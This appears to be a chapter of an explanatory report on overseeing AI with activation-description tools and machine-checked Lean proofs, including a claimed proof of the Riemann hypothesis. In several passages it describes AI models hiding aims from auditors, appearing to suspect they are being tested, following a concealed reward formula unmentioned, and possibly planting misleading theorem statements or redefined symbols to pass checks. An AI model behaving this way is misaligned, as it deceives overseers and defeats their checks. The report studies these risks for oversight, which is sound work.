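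Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports these success rates for auditors without access to the model's training data. In earlier experiments, success had depended on that access. The improvement is large, but an overseer who relied on one such audit would still miss the aim more than five times out of six. The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Descriptions of activations from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not the aim behind them.

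Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used facts they did not have to plant. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written, or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore contained knowledge that the model did not use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did better still from the text alone, so this test would be less useful for a leading model.

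### Is the second model reading or guessing?

A model that describes another model's activations may be using them only to work out what text the other model was reading, then answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by giving a model the original text without the activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, it was right 64 per cent of the time, the same as a model that had been trained to describe activations and was given them.

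The researchers then trained one model on details about invented people. A describing model that had not been trained on these details got none of them right. When only the describing model had been trained on them, it answered correctly 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. A true translation would have contained nothing about these people, because the model being described had not been trained on the details. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of the correct answers, but not all.

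The activation oracle's results with invented people are a partial reply. Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the people's details so that a name gave no clue to someone's country or favourite food, and the oracle had not learned these details. Its scores of 14 and 35 per cent suggest that it read something from the activations, though not reliably.

An activation oracle's mistakes are a problem because it seldom expresses doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they confidently invented details when pressed. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and found a way to filter the answers that takes little computation. In one test with secret words, an oracle was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked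 the same question ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3 per cent of the answers they kept were right. But the filter left no answer for about four questions in five.

Agreement can't expose an error that the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that researchers trained further on activations from a model with a particular secret word. This training made the oracles worse at reporting the word, although the researchers had expected it to produce specialists and the word was still detectable inside the oracles. When the oracles answered wrongly, their confidence was usually high.

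### Useful descriptions can still be false

Natural language autoencoders also produce false claims. In one case, the text mentioned a white jacket that was not in the model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise readers to look for themes and confirm them by other means. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate.

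Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation accurately from its description does not show that the description is true. They imagine an activation described in two parts, first as one that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, the second part, which is the one an overseer wants, could be false or missing without affecting the score.

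Some evidence supports their argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the rebuilt activations more than deleting false ones did, but false claims on roughly the right subject also helped. Bazzani and Mossing found that the rebuilt activations kept improving over long training while performance on some of their other tests declined. They reduced false claims by rewarding true ones directly, but did so only briefly at the end of training because doing it for longer made the descriptions vague.

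There is no known right answer to check against when the question is whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, descriptions of Claude's activations indicated such suspicion on 26 per cent of problems from a well-known coding test and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting test questions to look more realistic tended to reduce the signs of suspicion. Together, these results make it likely that the descriptions reflect a real difference. Šekrst and Geld object that the difference could come from the artificial style of the prompts, without the model believing it is being tested.

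### Changing the activation

A stronger check is to change the part of the model that a description refers to and see whether the model behaves as expected. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas appeared to be active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in this way.

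Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description had some connection with the plan, but adding anything about mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse".

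Another of their experiments avoids that problem. They asked the model for an odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they edited the description so that even numbers were penalised, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit did not specify which number to choose, so this is better evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

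These interventions are the best answer to the objection that the descriptions are merely plausible. But they take work, and each one tests only one claim about one case.

### Explaining ordinary behaviour

Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces that even simple tools can detect. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of some of their secret-keeping models, but a secret word still stands out if nothing in the prompt mentions it.

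Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked at odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model explained code that picked a random number using two settings named "max" and "min". It said the result would be between 2 and 9, when it could be as high as 11. The names had misled the model. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

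They collected many such cases and asked an AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes the AI saw only the conversation, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or descriptions of features. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's text explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that did alter the behaviour.

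This is the most discouraging result so far for overseers, because they most want these tools to explain why a model did something. But the test was incomplete, because the researchers did not let the predictor change activations, which would have come close to running the experiment itself. Some outcomes may also have been impossible to predict from any description.

The tools could still be useful for suggesting explanations for people to test, but other models can do that too. Karvonen and Ong's team took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped explain strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. Each model's first three guesses included the right cause at least 60 per cent of the time. Guesses can also be tested by changing the prompt, and a full investigation costs only about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating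 model. But such tests work only if someone has noticed the behaviour and can think of a change that would reveal its cause, which may be impossible if a model is hiding its aim.

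## Can machine-checked proofs let people oversee AI work they cannot follow?

An overseer can check some kinds of AI work without knowing the model's reasons or aims. The best example is a formal proof, which is a mathematical proof written in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the basic rules of logic. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. People put about 20 years of combined work into a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

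The Fermat proof is written in Lean, a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's users share a library called Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

### How Lean checks a proof

This is a short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem more_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

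The first two lines are the statement that for any whole number n there is (∃) a number p that is at least n and (∧) prime, so there are infinitely many primes. The third line is the proof, which cites a theorem already in Mathlib.

Lean translates all this into a much simpler language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. Here the kernel confirms that the cited theorem proves exactly this statement. In a longer proof, it checks every step this way. If the third line had cited a theorem about even numbers, the kernel would have rejected the proof.

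Mathematicians seldom write out every step of a machine-checked proof. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that nobody has to trust a tactic, however complicated, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. The same applies to a proof written by an AI model. Even a dishonest author needs valid steps to pass the check, so an overseer doesn't have to judge the model's intentions.

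The overseer still has to trust Lean's logic and its kernel. The logic is the smaller worry. Logicians had already shown that Lean's rules are consistent if standard set theory is, given an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, and *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) established a closer connection between the two systems. But the kernel is ordinary software and can have bugs. In July 2026, a false disproof of a famous conjecture passed both the kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda, a separately written checker, because each had a different bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

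In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson complained that Lean's kernel does too much. He also said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Soon afterwards, a researcher at OpenAI looked for more bugs in Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in security, and found several. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

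As of *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. The Lean reference manual nevertheless classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommends stricter checks for them.

### When the statement is wrong

The kernel cannot tell whether a statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone replaces the "and" in the theorem about primes with an arrow (→), which means "if … then":

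```
theorem more_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p → p.Prime :=
  ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
```

Lean accepts this too, but the statement now requires only a number p such that, if p is at least n, then p is prime. Because 2 is prime, it works for every n, and the theorem would still be true if 2 were the only prime. Every step of the proof is valid, just as a ledger can balance when one of its prices is false.

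The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious translation into Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model could easily disprove that version and truthfully report that Lean had accepted the proof.

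In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might easily have assumed so.

The statement of an advanced theorem can also be very long. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the catalogue's 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A false statement should have no proof, so this is good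 evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, but not against mistakes like the arrow, which make a statement easier to prove.

Even a correct statement with a valid proof can give readers too much confidence in the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written argument about the equations for fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the two did not correspond. The Lean proof establishes the theorem it states, but not that the written argument is sound. They also argue that no computer program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. This claim concerns the worst case, and people can still check a short statement by reading it.

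In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but warn against haste. They think a poorly run attempt to formalise all of mathematics would probably do lasting damage.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) into another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

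Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

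The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they answered four questions Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier.

| Question | How they answered it | Who or what did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had read it | People |
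| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors | Computers |
| Does the code prove that statement and not another? | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Computers |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers went through the proof | Computers |

People can read the formal statement in a minute. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean needs a value for every input.

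The statement was also older than the proof, so Alpöge could not have chosen an easier one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. The contributors had added it to the mathlib library "just for fun", according to the accompanying note, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*.

Even a short statement depends on many definitions, including those of a complex number and the zeta function. Alpöge also proved four related theorems, and Sutherland's file of the five statements contains 51,692 definitions, theorems and other items, almost all from Mathlib. The certifiers could hardly have reread these in a day, so they relied on the people who had reviewed Mathlib over the years. Sutherland did confirm that the proof used the official Mathlib files, byte for byte.

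A dishonest proof could change what a symbol means somewhere in its 175,187 files, so that the last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but is trivial. To guard against this, two programs compared the theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib (third row of the table). The Lean manual reserves this test for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI".

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein checked both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He compiled every file of the original, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel and nanoda. The shorter version passed the same kinds of test, including a five-hour run with six kernels.

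Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so their work was not fully independent of the company. But many other people compiled the same code and got identical output, and both men published files that let anyone repeat their work. Sutherland says this requires roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. Someone who has never studied number theory can therefore have every step of the proof checked, which was impossible when a few specialists had to judge a long written argument.

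### Correct but not yet understood

The checks established that the Riemann hypothesis is true but did not explain why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. The 265-page second version reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims that it does not yet prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the main ideas to take years.

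Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". He says he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most people will take the Riemann proof on trust, but they can test this authority by running the checkers again. They cannot test an expert's opinion that way.

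Understanding a proof still helps an overseer judge whether the result matters and notice if the theorem is not quite the one people wanted. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now tests for understanding separately. For the 2027 conference, each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains it. The reason given in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* is that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them.

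STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare their slides but require them to give the talk themselves. Reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the work.

A video is a weak test of correctness, since an author can clearly explain a proof that is wrong. Watching it also takes time. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice the number submitted in each of the previous two years. The rules do not require reviewers to watch any videos, but if each lasts 25 minutes, watching all of them once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

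### Proving that a program works

Engineers can write a specification for software, and a person or an AI model can prove in the same way that the program meets it. A proof for the shop's refund program would cover every possible order, whereas its 48 tests covered only 48 cases.

Suppose the shop specifies that a refund must never exceed what the customer paid. A program that never refunds anything meets this specification. The shop could add that anyone who returns an item within 30 days gets the full price back. But if it doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, a model could count them from the order rather than the delivery, and a customer whose parcel took five weeks would get nothing. The proof would still be valid, just as parts made to badly chosen tolerances can pass inspection and still not fit together.

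Even so, a proof can rule out many serious faults. Some makers of safety-critical equipment use CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run). Its developers proved that its translation preserves what the code does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues independently tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. They reported more than 325 bugs in all. They used about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found bugs only in parts that the proof did not cover.

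AI is making such proofs much easier to produce. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded for 27 per cent of the specifications in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language whose software fills in much of the proof automatically.

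A year later, Claude had written a whole proof checker, called con-leche, and proved it consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. Lean now comes with it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, like the one that let the false disproof through in July. Con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on a powerful computer. An older version had correctly given no verdict, because the proof used a kind of definition it did not support.

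The proof about con-leche assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so people still need to trust that kernel. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so at least one of the checkers would probably reject a false proof.

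A proof checker is unusually easy to specify because its main requirement is that it never accept a false proof. That requirement is incomplete, since a checker that rejected every proof would meet it. People know that the checker con-leche is useful because it also accepts all of Mathlib. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove will become a larger part of an engineer's work. Lorica (2026) discussed the growing importance of specifications with de Moura in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

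### Can anyone specify "harmless"?

Nobody knows how to write a general specification for "harmless" or "what the user wanted". Suppose an AI agent emails a hotel to cancel a booking in two different cases. In one, the guest asked it to cancel. In the other, the guest loses her wedding venue. The two emails may be identical, so the specification would have to include what each guest wanted, which they may never have written down or fully decided. It would also have to cover what happens after the email leaves the computer.

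An engineer might instead define a harmless action as one that a second AI model, trained on people's judgments, rates as harmless. In principle, someone could then prove that the agent takes only such actions. But if the second model wrongly rated the cancellation as harmless, the guest would still lose her venue even though the theorem was true.

Narrower limits are much easier to specify. An engineer can require that an agent never spend more than $100 without approval, and prove that the payment software enforces the limit. The proof can leave out the agent's model because the software would block a larger unapproved payment regardless of the model's output, though the agent could still waste the $100.

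Researchers disagree about how far to extend this approach. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path that guarantees control of highly capable AI. They proposed hardware that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met the hardware's requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues asked in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the AI system will meet that specification. They would accept weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of failure.

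The case for machine-checked proofs rests partly on the weakness of testing. Testers can try only a small share of situations, and an AI that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. A proof covers every situation that the mathematical model includes. The objection that nobody could write proofs about such large systems is less convincing now that AI has written proofs millions of lines long and small programs have checked them.

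Critics have a stronger objection to the other two ingredients, the model of the world and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the world, and that nobody can model people and their surroundings accurately enough to guarantee that an AI system won't harm them. Supporters can reply that engineers already design bridges and aircraft with imperfect models by leaving a margin for error. But engineers know roughly what loads a bridge must bear, and no one has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose AI system could do harm.

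Regulators could reasonably require proofs for narrow properties, such as a spending limit or the isolation of one customer's data from another's. A law that required a proof of safety in general would leave each company to decide what "safe" meant, and a company could choose a statement that was easy to prove. To prevent this, the regulator would have to write the statement to be proved before the company began its proof.
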